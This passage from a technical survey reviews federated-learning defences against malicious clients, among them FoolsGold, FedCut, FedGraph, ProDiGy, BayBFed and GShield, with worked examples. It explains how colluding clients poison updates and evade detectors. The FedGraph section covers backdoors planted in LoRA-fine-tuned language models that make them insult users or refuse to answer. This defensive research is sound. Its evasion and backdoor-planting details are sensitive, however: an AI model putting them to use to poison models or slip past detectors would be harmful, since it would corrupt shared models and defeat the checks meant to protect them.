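HMP-GAE has another weakness if the server follows the printed equations. It evaluates each client by the product $BA$ but averages $B$ and $A$ separately, and different pairs of matrices can have the same product. For example, suppose $B$ and $A$ are single numbers, six clients send $B=1$ and $A=1$, and a malicious client sends $B=100$ and $A=0.01$. Every product is 1, so the malicious client looks the same as the others and stays within the limit of the threat model. With equal weights, the averages are about 15.1 and 0.86, and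 the global product rises from 1 to about 13. The paper describes the input to the defence in its experiments as the flattened low-rank update. If this means the server compared $B$ and $A$ themselves, the attack would have been visible.

### Trained detectors

Some defences train a graph neural network to recognise malicious clients. FedGNC, presented in *A semantic-aware GNN malicious node detection framework via training-bias timing-sequence modeling* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), builds a graph of clients' updates over several rounds. Its detector is based on GraphSAGE, a network that summarises each node's neighbourhood, and looks for changes in how a client behaves and which clients it resembles. Liang and colleagues report detection accuracy 5% to 10% above their baseline and about 3% above the best existing methods. AGAT-FL, from *Adaptive graph attention-based federated learning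 for IoT intrusion detection*, gives every client a trust score using a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. It also measures how far each update lies from normal behaviour using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much updates usually vary in each direction. A detector trained on examples of attacks can pick up subtle patterns that a fixed distance misses, even when malicious clients are not far from the rest, but it assumes that future attacks will resemble those examples. Krum, FLAME and autoencoders that learn only from the current updates do not make this assumption. An average gain over known attack types does not measure how well such a detector would handle a new one.

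## The view that attackers resemble one another too much

Honest clients produce different updates because they train on different data, but colluding clients share a goal, which gives their updates a common feature that honest updates lack. On this view, a server should suspect clients whose updates are unusually similar, not clients whose updates merely differ from the rest. Most designers instead assume that benign updates align with some reference model or pattern. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes similarity-based detection, which relies on this assumption, as a common approach.

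The simple model from the first section shows why colluders should be alike. Suppose every colluder's update contains an extra part $a$, the push towards the attacker's goal, at right angles to the shared signal $s$. With $A$ for the squared length of $a$, the expected cosines are

$$\text{honest pair: }\frac{S}{S+V}\qquad\text{colluding pair: }\frac{S+A}{S+A+V}\qquad\text{mixed pair: }\frac{S}{\sqrt{(S+V)(S+A+V)}}$$

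In this model, colluding attackers always resemble one another more than honest clients do, and honest clients resemble one another more than they resemble attackers, so the two views are compatible. The sizes of these gaps depend on the strength of the signal. With $V=1$, $A=4$ and a strong signal ($S=4$), the cosine is 0.80 between honest clients, 0.89 between colluders and 0.60 for mixed pairs. With a weak signal ($S=0.25$), the values are 0.20, 0.81 and 0.10. Excessive agreement is therefore easiest to spot when honest clients have little in common. These results assume that colluders' updates vary as much as honest ones, and attackers can break that assumption by deliberately adding variation.

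### Ten clients

An invented example shows how much it matters which clients send similar updates. Ten clients send updates of length 1. Seven are honest and three are malicious, and the server knows the number of malicious clients, $f=3$. The table gives the cosine for each kind of pair in two cases.

| | Honest pair | Malicious pair | Mixed pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
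| Case B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The squared distance between two updates of length 1 is $2(1-\cos)$. For each client, Krum adds up the squared distances to its $n-f-2=5$ nearest neighbours, then picks the client with the lowest total.

In Case A, an honest client's five nearest neighbours are all honest, at a squared distance of 1.4 each, so it scores 7.0. A malicious client's five nearest neighbours are two accomplices at 0.1 and three honest clients at 1.6, so it scores 5.0. Krum picks a malicious client because it has the lower score. In Case B, an honest client scores $5\times0.2=1.0$ and a malicious one scores $2\times1.4+3\times1.8=8.2$, so Krum picks an honest client.

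Three attackers out of ten is within Krum's limit in both cases, but Krum fails in Case A because the honest updates are too far apart. With these numbers, its proof would require an expected cosine of about 0.99 between honest clients. A rule that simply penalizes agreement catches the attackers in Case A but fails in Case B, where it penalizes the honest clients.

### FoolsGold

In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) set out to stop an attacker who can create as many fake clients, or Sybils, as needed. Any assumed limit on the malicious share is unrealistic against such an attacker. They first showed that an attack can succeed with very few Sybils. Ten honest clients each held the MNIST images of a different digit, and the Sybils held images of 1 labelled as 7. One Sybil made the global model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s, and two Sybils raised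 this to 96.2%. The two Sybils were a small minority of the twelve clients, but they outweighed the honest training on 1s because only one honest client had any.

Their defence, FoolsGold, lowers the weight of clients whose updates point the same way:

1. The server adds up all the updates each client has sent so far. Updates from small batches are noisy, so two Sybils may look different in any one round, but the noise averages out in the sum while their common goal remains.
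2. It computes the cosine $c_{ij}$ between the sums of every pair of clients. It can give more weight to parameters that strongly influence the output. In deep networks it compares only the last layer.
3. It records each client's highest cosine with any other client, $v_i$.
4. It "pardons" honest clients that happen to resemble a Sybil. If $v_j>v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$ when scoring client $i$. Suppose an honest client's closest match is a Sybil, at 0.60, and the Sybils match one another at 0.95. The honest client's cosine then counts as only 0.38.
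5. It sets $\alpha_i=1-\max_j c_{ij}$ and divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one.
6. It replaces $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i}+0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1, and multiplies the client's update by the result.

When the constant $\kappa$ is 1, the last step gives no weight to clients whose $\alpha_i$ is below about 0.38 and full weight to those above about 0.62. Without this step, an attacker with many Sybils could have a large total influence even if each Sybil had a small weight.

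FoolsGold does not need a benign majority or an estimate of $f$. Dividing by the largest $\alpha_i$ assumes only that at least one client is honest, though the honest clients must together hold data for every class. In the most extreme test, FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils against ten honest clients on MNIST. More Sybils make the similarity between attackers clearer. The defence did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other attackers' updates to match, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a method such as Multi-Krum.

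Suppose the cosines in the ten-client example are those of the summed updates. FoolsGold then weights the clients correctly in Case A, where the honest clients have $\alpha=0.70$ and the attackers 0.05. After rescaling, these values become 1 and 0.07, so the honest clients get full weight and the attackers get none. In Case B, the honest clients have $\alpha=0.10$ and the attackers 0.70, so all seven honest clients get no weight and the three attackers determine the new global model.

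Fung and colleagues' own comparison of FoolsGold with Multi-Krum resembled Case A. Each client held data for a single digit, so the clients' data were as different as possible, and Multi-Krum was given the exact number of Sybils. It removed honest clients because their updates varied more than the Sybils' did, and it failed once Sybils made up more than about a third of the clients. FoolsGold still worked with nine Sybils against ten honest clients.

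They also looked for something like Case B by giving honest clients increasingly similar data. Even when every client drew its data uniformly from all classes, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, because sampling noise kept the honest updates apart and the Sybils' last-layer updates still stood out. A low attack success rate does not rule out false alarms, however. In one test on network-intrusion data, FoolsGold penalised an honest client as if it were colluding with the lone attacker. It also gave one of five honest clients almost no weight in the HMP-GAE experiments described above. Whether noise keeps honest updates apart also depends on how the clients train. Li, Ngai and Voigt found that with IID data and 50 local steps, honest updates can point in almost the same direction.

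Using the history of past updates removes batch noise but not the lasting effect of a client's data, so two honest clients with the same kind of data also come to look more alike as the rounds pass. Fung and colleagues turned off both the history and the weighting of parameters in their main experiments and tested each separately, so the main results show the effect of similarity within single rounds. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023), which adapts FoolsGold to networks without a central server, notes that keeping a history takes memory for a model-sized vector per client, and that comparing every pair takes computation that grows with the square of the number of clients.

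### FedCut and FLAegis

FoolsGold judges each client by its single closest match. Gu, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *FedCut*, instead look for whole groups of colluders. They treat this as community detection, the problem of finding groups of nodes in a graph with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. In their similarity graph, the edge between two clients has weight

$$A_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|\Delta_i-\Delta_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

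where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.

A cut divides the nodes into groups, and its cost is the total weight of the edges between groups. Minimising this cost alone tends to split off single nodes with weak links. The normalised cut avoids this by dividing each group's outgoing weight by the group's volume, which is the sum of all edge weights at its nodes:

$$\text{Ncut}=\sum_{c}\frac{\text{weight leaving group }c}{\text{volume of group }c}$$

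In the five-client matrix from the first section, the edge weights between {A, B, C} and {D, E} add up to 0.60, and the two groups have volumes of 5.10 and 2.50. The normalized cut for this division is $0.60/5.10+0.60/2.50\approx0.36$. Splitting off D alone gives $1.25/1.25+1.25/6.35\approx1.20$.

Trying every division is impossible for large graphs, so spectral methods use the graph Laplacian, $L=D-A$. Here $A$ is the matrix of edge weights and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with each node's total edge weight. If every client $i$ gets a number $x_i$, then

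$$x^\top Lx=\sum_{i<j}A_{ij}(x_i-x_j)^2$$

This sum is small when strongly linked clients have similar numbers. It is zero when the numbers are constant within each group and no edges join the groups. The Laplacian therefore has one zero eigenvalue for each separate group. If weak edges join the groups, these eigenvalues stay close to zero, and their eigenvectors still assign nearly the same number to all members of a group.

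FedCut uses the closely related matrix $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, in which well-separated groups produce eigenvalues near 1 instead of 0. The server averages this matrix over all rounds so far, sorts the eigenvalues, and sets the number of groups, $c$, to the number of eigenvalues before the largest drop. It then runs K-means on the first $c$ eigenvectors to assign clients to groups. This does not in general find the optimal normalised cut, although Gu and colleagues state that it does. The eigenvectors solve an easier problem, in which the numbers assigned to each client can take any value, and K-means then turns those numbers into groups.

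After the cut, FedCut must still decide which group is honest. It normally keeps the largest one, and Gu and colleagues assume that all honest updates lie within a fixed distance of their average. Krum and FLAME take the same view. FedCut switches to the opposite view, that attackers resemble one another too much, when the number of groups exceeds half the number of clients. Suppose 30 attackers among 100 clients all copy one honest client. The attackers and that client form one tight group of 31, and each of the other 69 honest clients looks like a separate group, which makes 70 groups in total. FedCut then treats every group with more than one member as colluders and removes its links before looking for the largest group again. The honest client that the attackers copied is excluded with them, as would be any two honest clients with almost identical updates.

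Because of this switch, FedCut can handle both cases of the ten-client example if $\sigma$ is suitable. In Case A it would find eight groups, with each of the seven honest clients alone and the attackers together, and remove the attackers for being too alike. In Case B it would find four groups and keep the largest, which contains the seven honest clients. The server picks the $\sigma$ that produces the largest drop between eigenvalues. But a very large $\sigma$ makes all clients look the same, which also produces a large drop, so Gu and colleagues have to restrict the range of $\sigma$ in advance.

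They use an artificial test to illustrate the need to count groups. It has ten honest updates and eight malicious ones, each a single number. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 runs in which the aggregate did not point away from the honest average.

| Malicious updates | Krum | K-means with two groups | FedCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tight group | 34.5 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Two tight groups | 86.1 | 3.5 | 99.6 |
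| Near-copies of the lowest honest value | 29.6 | 33.7 | 98.7 |

K-means fails when the colluders split into separate groups because it assumes there is only one malicious group. The test is slightly unfair to Krum, since eight attackers among 18 clients is just above the number Krum is designed to tolerate.

In the main experiments, 30 of 100 clients were malicious and the data were IID. On CIFAR-10, FedCut's accuracy averaged 66.7% across nine attacks and a no-attack baseline, and never fell below 63.1%. Krum averaged 56.7% and fell as low as 9.9%. Most of Krum's deficit came from two attacks, one designed against Krum and one in which the attackers copied an honest client. Against the other seven, Krum stayed between 63% and 65%. Colluders who exploit a defence's assumption can therefore do far more damage than its average accuracy suggests.

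*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) also uses spectral clustering but decides which group is malicious purely by size. The server divides the range of weights into 45 bands, replaces each weight with a symbol for its band and computes cosines between the clients' sequences. If clustering finds more than one group, the server divides the clients into two and flags the smaller group as malicious. This size rule assumes that fewer than half the clients are malicious, but not that the attackers are unusually alike.

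FLAegis is less accurate when few or no clients are malicious. In tests on FEMNIST with 50 clients and no attackers, it wrongly flagged 18% to 24% of clients. When 10% of clients were malicious and used the min-max attack, which keeps malicious updates within the spread of other updates, it classified about 73% of clients correctly, while flagging nobody would have been correct for about 90%. Against the same attack, detection accuracy was above 97% when 20% to 40% of clients were malicious. Mármol Campos and colleagues add a second defence, a robust way of averaging the remaining updates, which kept the final model's accuracy near 83% in most tests, compared with 84.5% for plain averaging without an attack.

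Converting weights to symbols made some colluders harder to detect. When attackers copied an honest client, FLAegis classified every client correctly using cosines of the raw weights. With symbols, its accuracy fell from 94% to 82% as the malicious share of clients rose from 10% to 40%. Identical updates are already easy to find in the raw weights, so a step meant to exaggerate differences did not improve detection.

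### FedGraph

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, apply the idea of excessive agreement to large language models that clients fine-tune with LoRA. They argue that benign updates in this setting are dispersed because clients have different data, while a shared backdoor makes malicious updates consistent. They therefore think that comparing each update with a norm works poorly, and that the server should look at how clients relate to one another.

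FedGraph joins two clients with an edge if the cosine between their updates is above 0.8. It then describes every client by three numbers, which Chen and colleagues call its fingerprint:

- Degree is the number of edges the client has.
- Betweenness measures how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others. A client that links two otherwise separate groups has a high value.
- Closeness measures how near the client is to all others, as one divided by the sum of its shortest-path distances to them.

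The server clusters the fingerprints with HDBSCAN, the algorithm that FLAME uses on the models themselves. It sets the minimum cluster size to $n/2+1$, which is six for ten clients, and gives no weight to clients outside the cluster. The fingerprints reduce each client's almost 17 million trainable parameters to three numbers that describe its position in the graph, so clients with similar positions can be clustered together even if their updates differ.

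The experiments used ten clients, four of them malicious, and three models with about seven billion parameters each (LLaMA2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). Each malicious client poisoned half of its data. Chen and colleagues tested five kinds of trigger and four goals, such as making the model insult the user or refuse to answer. They measured detection on the insult task with LLaMA2, first with the full method and then with one of the three numbers left out.

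| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| FedGraph | 95.50% | 2.33% |
| Without closeness | 91.50% | 3.50% |
| Without degree | 90.75% | 5.33% |
| Without betweenness | 84.50% | 7.33% |
| FLAME | 15.94% | 49.50% |

Three of the averages Chen and colleagues report do not match their results for the five triggers. They give 91.00% and 2.50% for the version without closeness, and the table shows the recalculated values instead. They give FLAME's detection rate as 15.94%, but it should be 19.00%, which does not affect the comparison.

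FLAME did worse than chance, flagging half the honest clients and less than a fifth of the attackers. This would be expected if the four attackers formed the densest group in the round. FLAME requires a cluster of at least six, so a cluster built around the attackers would include two honest clients and exclude the other four. The detection rate would then be zero and the false alarm rate 67%. The rates for the simplest trigger were close to these, at 7.5% and 61%.

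In the ablation, betweenness appears to be the most useful of the three numbers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to attackers forming tight groups while also trying to bridge groups of honest clients. The fingerprints they publish do not support this explanation, because every client, honest or malicious, has a betweenness of zero in both of the representative patterns shown. Betweenness may matter in less clear-cut rounds, but these examples do not show what it detects there.

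The same fingerprints show that FedGraph can remove attackers even when honest clients have more close matches than the attackers do. In one pattern, the four attackers are all linked to one another, with fingerprints of about (3, 0, 0.34), and the six honest clients have no edges, with fingerprints of (0, 0, 0). This fits the idea that attackers agree too much. In the other pattern, the attackers' fingerprints are almost the same as before, but the six honest clients are also all linked to one another, with fingerprints of about (5, 0, 0.65), and FedGraph still removes the attackers.

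FedGraph therefore flags clients whose structural role is in the minority, whether or not they resemble one another. When the graph consists of separate groups whose members are all linked to one another, betweenness is zero and the other two numbers depend mostly on the size of a client's group. HDBSCAN keeps the clients with the fingerprint that more than half of them share. In Case A of the ten-client example, the seven honest clients have no edges and the three attackers have two each. In Case B, the honest clients have six edges each and the attackers have none. FedGraph removes the attackers in both cases, but if the labels were reversed, so that seven clients were malicious and three honest, it would remove the honest clients in both. Unlike FoolsGold, FedGraph needs a benign majority, which Chen and colleagues assume.

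Relying on roles also makes small attacks hard to detect. If honest clients have no edges, a lone attacker looks just like them because it has none either. With one malicious client out of ten, the detection rate fell to between 30% and 40%, and the false alarm rate was between 8% and 14%. Chen and colleagues point out that such attacks are also weak. Under plain averaging, four of the five triggers worked at most 13% of the time, though the fifth worked 37% of the time. With three attackers, however, FedGraph caught only 17% of the clients that planted a backdoor activated by the year 2024, and the backdoor worked 34% of the time, compared with 31% under plain averaging.

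FedGraph's success in blocking attacks also varied with the attacker's goal. On the insult task, it reduced the attack success rate to 4% or less for every model and trigger. When the goal was to make the model misjudge the sentiment of film reviews, the rate was between 29% and 50%, far above the figure of less than 10% in the abstract. The task has only two answers, so even a clean model will often give the one the attacker wants, and this probably explains most of the rate, rather than a remaining backdoor. Averaged over the three models and five triggers, models trained with FedGraph gave the attacker's answer to 41% of inputs with the trigger and 40% of inputs without it, compared with 67% and 40% under plain averaging. FedGraph therefore reduced the trigger's effect much more than the attack success rates suggest.

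The poor quality of the trained models raises a larger doubt. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity of 353 with FedGraph and more than 100,000 with plain averaging, FLAME and a third defence. Lower is better, and 353 is still very high for a modern language model. FedGraph's BLEU score, which measures the overlap between generated and reference text, was 0.013 out of 1. The detection results may differ in a federation that trains a usable model.

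### ProDiGy

Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, combine the two views in one score. A client does well if its update is reasonably close to many others but not part of a suspiciously tight group. For each client $k$, the server sorts the other clients by squared distance, so that $\delta_{k,i}$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest. The proximity score is

$$s_p(k)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{n-f-1}\delta_{k,i}}$$

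The sum leaves out the $f-1$ nearest neighbours, who could all be accomplices, and the $f$ farthest, who could all be attackers. A colluder therefore gains nothing here from being close to its accomplices. The dissimilarity score looks only at the client and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours:

$$s_d(k)=\frac{\sigma_k}{\|\mu_k\|}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the average of these $f$ updates and $\sigma_k$ is their standard deviation, the square root of their average squared distance from $\mu_k$. A tight group has a small $\sigma_k$ and so a low score. The server multiplies each client's two scores, discards the $f$ clients with the lowest products and averages the rest, weighted by their products.

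In the ten-client example, $f=3$, so the proximity score uses the third to sixth nearest neighbours and the dissimilarity score uses groups of three.

| | Proximity | Dissimilarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, honest | 0.179 | 0.935 | 0.167 |
| Case A, malicious | 0.156 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| Case B, honest | 1.250 | 0.267 | 0.334 |
| Case B, malicious | 0.139 | 0.935 | 0.130 |

ProDiGy removes the three attackers in both cases. In Case A, the proximity scores hardly differ, and ProDiGy removes the attackers because they are too alike. In Case B, it penalises the honest clients for agreeing with one another, but their proximity score is nine times the attackers', which more than offsets the penalty.

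Ergisi and colleagues tested ProDiGy on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients out of ten. They compared it with Krum, the median and other rules, each strengthened by first replacing every update with the average of its nearest neighbours. One of the attacks, "A little is enough", sends the average of the honest updates, shifted by a small multiple of their standard deviation. With IID data, one gradient step per round and no momentum, it reduced all the strengthened rules to 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. ProDiGy reached 77.4%, compared with 78.5% without an attack. When clients took ten local steps and used momentum, which smooths updates over rounds, the other rules reached about 80% and ProDiGy 84.4%. Its lead was much larger when clients' data differed strongly.

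ProDiGy's formula works so well against this attack because all the malicious clients send the same vector. If there are exactly $f$ of them, each one's group of $f$ updates consists of identical copies, so $\sigma_k$ is zero, which makes the client's score zero. The same applies to "Fall of Empires", in which all the attackers send the same negative multiple of the honest average. Most of ProDiGy's advantage comes from these two attacks, which are the easiest for a penalty on agreement to catch. ProDiGy did worse than the strengthened rules against sign flipping, in which each attacker reverses its own gradient, so the malicious updates differ. With IID data and single steps, its accuracy was 67.8%, compared with 70.7% to 72.3% for the strengthened rules.

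ProDiGy also depends on the right value of $f$. If the server assumes four attackers when there are three, each colluder's group includes an honest client, and identical updates no longer score zero. The server also discards $f$ clients in every round, even when all of them are honest. This did no measurable harm with IID data, but otherwise the discarded clients may be the only ones with some kinds of data.

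### When honest clients agree

Suppose now that three of the seven honest clients are hospitals with similar patients, so that the cosine between any two of them is 0.9. Every other pair among the ten clients, honest or malicious, has a cosine of 0.3.

FoolsGold gives the three hospitals no weight because each has a close match, and it gives the other clients full weight. FedGraph finds three clients with two edges each and seven with none, so it removes the hospitals as the minority. ProDiGy also discards the hospitals, because their products are 0.048 and every other client's is at least 0.126. All three defences keep all three attackers, raising their share from 30% in a plain average to 43% of the remaining clients, so the server would have been better off with no defence. Krum instead rewards agreement and picks one of the hospitals.

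Tuning the defences cannot solve this, because the similarities would be the same if the three were colluders and the other seven honest, as with D and E in the five-client example. FoolsGold, FedGraph and ProDiGy would then be right, and Krum would pick an attacker. To tell the two situations apart, the server needs other information, such as what honest updates usually look like or how each client has behaved before.

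## The view that benign models follow a probability distribution or their own past

To tell similar hospitals from colluders, the server can estimate the average honest update and how much honest updates vary, then flag any update that would be improbable given those estimates. An update can be flagged for agreeing with the others too much or too little. If honest clients nearly always have cosine similarities close to 0.3 with one another, a cosine of 0.9 is as suspicious as one of −0.3.

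A server can also compare each client's update with a prediction based on that client's earlier updates. This does not require clients to resemble one another.

### Mahalanobis distance

The standard measure of how improbable a point is under a normal distribution is the Mahalanobis distance. For an update $x$, a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together, it is

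$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Suppose honest updates have two parameters, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 20, because honest updates rarely move the two parameters in opposite directions. If honest updates are normally distributed, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution, which supplies a cut-off. With two parameters, 97.5% of honest updates have a squared distance below 7.4, so the first update falls within this cut-off and the second exceeds it.

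This does not work on raw updates. If the server receives ten updates and subtracts their mean from each, the ten differences add up to zero, so they span at most nine directions. The covariance matrix therefore has a rank of at most nine, while the model has millions of parameters. The estimated variance is zero in every other direction, so the matrix has no inverse. *Random Subspace Learning Approach to High-Dimensional Outliers Detection* (2015) adds that the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of dimensions, which makes it impractical even at 500 dimensions.

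A pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without variance, does not help. If the ten updates span nine directions, each is 2.85 from the mean, whatever the attacker sends. If three colluders send identical updates and the other seven differ, the colluders' updates are 1.45 from the mean and the rest are still 2.85 from it, so the attackers' updates look the most normal.

A server can also add a fixed matrix to the covariance to make it invertible. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) reviews a method of this kind for data with more dimensions than cases. With ten updates, however, the added matrix alone would determine the variance in all but nine directions.

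### What compression can lose

Defences of this type therefore compress each update to a few numbers and assume that the compression preserves what distinguishes malicious updates from honest ones. Suppose honest updates vary around zero in their first two parameters and hardly at all in the third, so the server keeps only the first two. A malicious update of (0, 0, 5) is then reduced to (0, 0), which looks like a typical honest update.

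ROBPCA, a robust method for finding the main directions of variation, guards against this by measuring two distances. As *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) explains, the score distance measures how unusual a point is inside the compressed space, and the orthogonal distance measures how much of the point the compression left out. A high value of either makes the point an outlier. In the example, the attacker's score distance is 0 but its orthogonal distance is 5. GShield, described below, uses only a distance inside the compressed space, while autoencoder defences use only what the compression failed to reproduce.

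### Masking and contaminated baselines

The server also has to estimate what is normal, often from a set of updates that includes the attackers'. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), a paper on insurance statistics, describes two errors that can result when outliers distort such estimates. In masking, the outliers escape detection, and in swamping, ordinary points look like outliers.

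Suppose a server compresses ten updates to one score each. The seven honest clients score −1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the three attackers all score 4. The server flags any client more than two standard deviations from the mean. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 1.94, so the attackers have a z-score of

$$\frac{4-1.2}{1.94}=1.44$$

and pass. With the honest scores alone, the mean would be 0, the standard deviation 0.76 and the attackers' z-score 5.3.

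More extreme attackers would pass too. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the clients have the same score, their z-score can never exceed $\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$, because moving that score farther from the others raises the standard deviation along with the mean. For 30% of clients the limit is 1.53. A cut-off of 2 can therefore never catch attackers with identical scores if they make up 20% or more of the clients.

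The median and the median absolute deviation resist this better. Here the median is 0.5 and the median distance from it is 1. Multiplying that distance by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normal data. The attackers now score $3.5/1.48=2.36$, above the cut-off, while no honest client exceeds 1.01. With six attackers out of ten, the median would be 4 and the honest clients would be the outliers.

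The minimum covariance determinant serves a similar purpose for data with several dimensions. It estimates the mean and covariance from the most compact core of the data, the $h$ points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The core must contain more than half of the points, so with ten clients described by two numbers each, $h$ is at least six.

If a server learns its baseline once and never updates it, any contamination in that baseline is permanent. A baseline learned from all ten scores above accepts any score from −2.7 to 5.1, so the attackers can send updates that score 4 in every later round. The defences below address this in different ways.

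### BayBFed

*BayBFed* (Kumari, Rieger and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian models in which the number of groups can grow with the data. It argues that a probability distribution over a client's weights captures the effects of any training strategy, so the defence doesn't have to assume anything about the clients' data.

The server keeps a record for every client, called a Beta process, which consists of a concentration $c$ and a base measure $H$. Initially, $H$ is a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the weights in the first global model, and $c$ is a random number, 5 on average. When a client sends a model with $l$ weights $W_1,\dots,W_l$, the server updates the record:

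$$H\leftarrow\frac{c}{c+l}H+\frac{1}{c\,l}\sum_{k=1}^{l}W_k,\qquad c\leftarrow c+l$$

The record contains only the sum of the weights, so swapping two weights would leave it unchanged, even though the swap could change what the network does.

The formula also gives later updates almost no influence. The usual version divides the sum by $c+l$, which makes $H$ a running average. In the printed version, if the model has a million weights and $c$ starts at 5, the first update adds a fifth of its average weight to $H$, but the second adds about a millionth of its own, because $c$ has grown to over a million. If the code follows this formula, the record mostly reflects the client's first update, whose influence fades over time.

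To detect attackers, the server first adds the cosine between the client's model and the global model to each of the client's weights. It then forms one distribution for the client, using $H$, and one for each group of updates found so far. The grouping adapts the Chinese restaurant process, in which each new customer either joins an occupied table or starts a new one, so nobody has to fix the number of groups in advance. The server uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, to compare the client's distribution with that of each existing group and of a possible new group. The largest divergence is the client's suspicion score and also determines its group, so, unlike in ordinary clustering, a client joins the group it fits worst.

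The scores are probably not true Jensen–Shannon divergences. With natural logarithms, the divergence between two probability distributions cannot exceed about 0.69, but Kumari and colleagues plot their CIFAR-10 scores on a scale that runs to 5.

The server keeps clients whose score is below the round's average. Kumari and colleagues chose this rule because honest clients scored below average in their experiments. They also treat identical scores as suspicious and describe a second rule that removes clients with them, but their pseudocode does not include this step.

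A cut-off at the average always removes at least one client, even when none is attacking. It is also vulnerable to masking. If six honest clients score 1, three attackers score 5 and a fourth attacker sends a decoy that scores 100, the average is 12.1 and the server removes only the decoy.

In the reported tests against the constrain-and-scale attack, BayBFed nevertheless found every malicious model and flagged no honest ones on CIFAR-10, Reddit posts and traffic from internet-connected devices. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.2%, compared with 91.9% for FLAME. Detection on CIFAR-10 stayed perfect when each client held images of only one class, and when half of the 30 clients were malicious. These tests support the claim that the defence tolerates varied data, at least against this attack. Against an attack that plants backdoors using rare inputs, BayBFed reduced the backdoor's success rate from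 33.2% to 4.0%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 88.4% to 82.8%.

In another test, ten of the 30 clients were attackers that tried to keep their base measure close to an honest one. When they gave equal weight to this and to their ordinary training goal, which included the backdoor, the server caught all ten. When they gave all the weight to evasion, the server caught none and flagged three honest clients. The backdoor still failed, but this is little evidence of robustness because the attackers' training no longer included it. Kumari and colleagues did not test any weighting between these two, where an attacker would look for a compromise.

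### GShield

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, avoid contamination by learning the baseline before any attack starts. Their defence has a safe phase, which lasted 5, 10 or 15 rounds in their experiments. In each of these rounds the server:

1. takes the last layer of every client's gradient and computes the cosine similarities between clients,
2. splits the clients into two clusters with K-means and treats the larger, denser one as benign,
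3. averages only that cluster's updates into the global model, and records the mean and standard deviation of its similarities.

At the end of the phase, the server averages these statistics and fits one normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. From then on it gives each client a similarity score $s_i$ and accepts the client if

$$\frac{|s_i-\mu|}{\sigma}\le z_\alpha$$

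where $z_\alpha$ is the cut-off. Sameera K. M. and colleagues call the left side a Mahalanobis distance. With a single number per client, it is just the size of the z-score. The rule works in both directions, so it rejects clients that are too similar as well as clients that are too different.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues write that GShield needs no clean auxiliary data and makes no assumptions about how clients' data are distributed. However, its safe phase requires several rounds of clean updates, which serve the same purpose as a clean dataset. A server that cannot rule out attackers in the first round cannot check that these updates are clean.

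The second claim fails at the clustering step. Like the clustering defences that preceded FLAME, GShield always rejects one of two groups, even during the safe phase, when the rejected clients are assumed to be honest. If all ten clients in the hospital example were honest, K-means would separate the three hospitals from the other seven, and the server would exclude one group from both the baseline and the global model. The method therefore assumes that the honest clients worth keeping form one dense cluster, but whether they do depends on their data.

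Using one fixed normal distribution also assumes that honest clients' similarity scores stay the same throughout training. Li, Lin and colleagues measured a drop in average cosine similarity after the first few rounds, which counts against this. If GShield learned a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05 early on, an honest client that later scored 0 would be six standard deviations below the mean. Last-layer gradients may change less than whole updates, but the experiments do not include the false alarm rates that would settle this. Sameera K. M. and colleagues leave updating the baseline during training to future work.

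The experiments compared GShield with Krum, FLAME, the median and the trimmed mean. They used 50 clients with moderately uneven data ($\alpha=0.5$). Between 5% and 25% of the clients were malicious and relabelled every example of one class as another. The table gives the percentage of test examples from the attacked class that the global model still classified correctly when 25% of the clients were malicious. The first two datasets contain network traffic, and the others contain images.

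| Dataset | Best other defence, 5 safe rounds | GShield, 5 safe rounds | GShield, 10 | GShield, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 | 0.2 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 62.3 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 59.9 | 83.7 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| FashionMNIST | 88.8 | 92.3 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| EMNIST | 87.3 | 97.9 | 91.9 | 88.4 |

GShield did best on all four datasets, by a huge margin on the first. The other defences also had the attack-free rounds, but only GShield could learn a baseline from them. On two datasets the results got worse with a longer safe phase, even though it should give a better baseline. Some of this may be variation between runs. On CIC-Darknet2020 with five safe rounds, FLAME preserved 36% of the attacked class against 5% malicious clients and 75% against 10%, although a larger attack should do at least as much harm. The paper's text also describes a 23% improvement on FashionMNIST with 5% malicious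 clients and five safe rounds, but the published table shows a lead of 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points.

### Variational autoencoders

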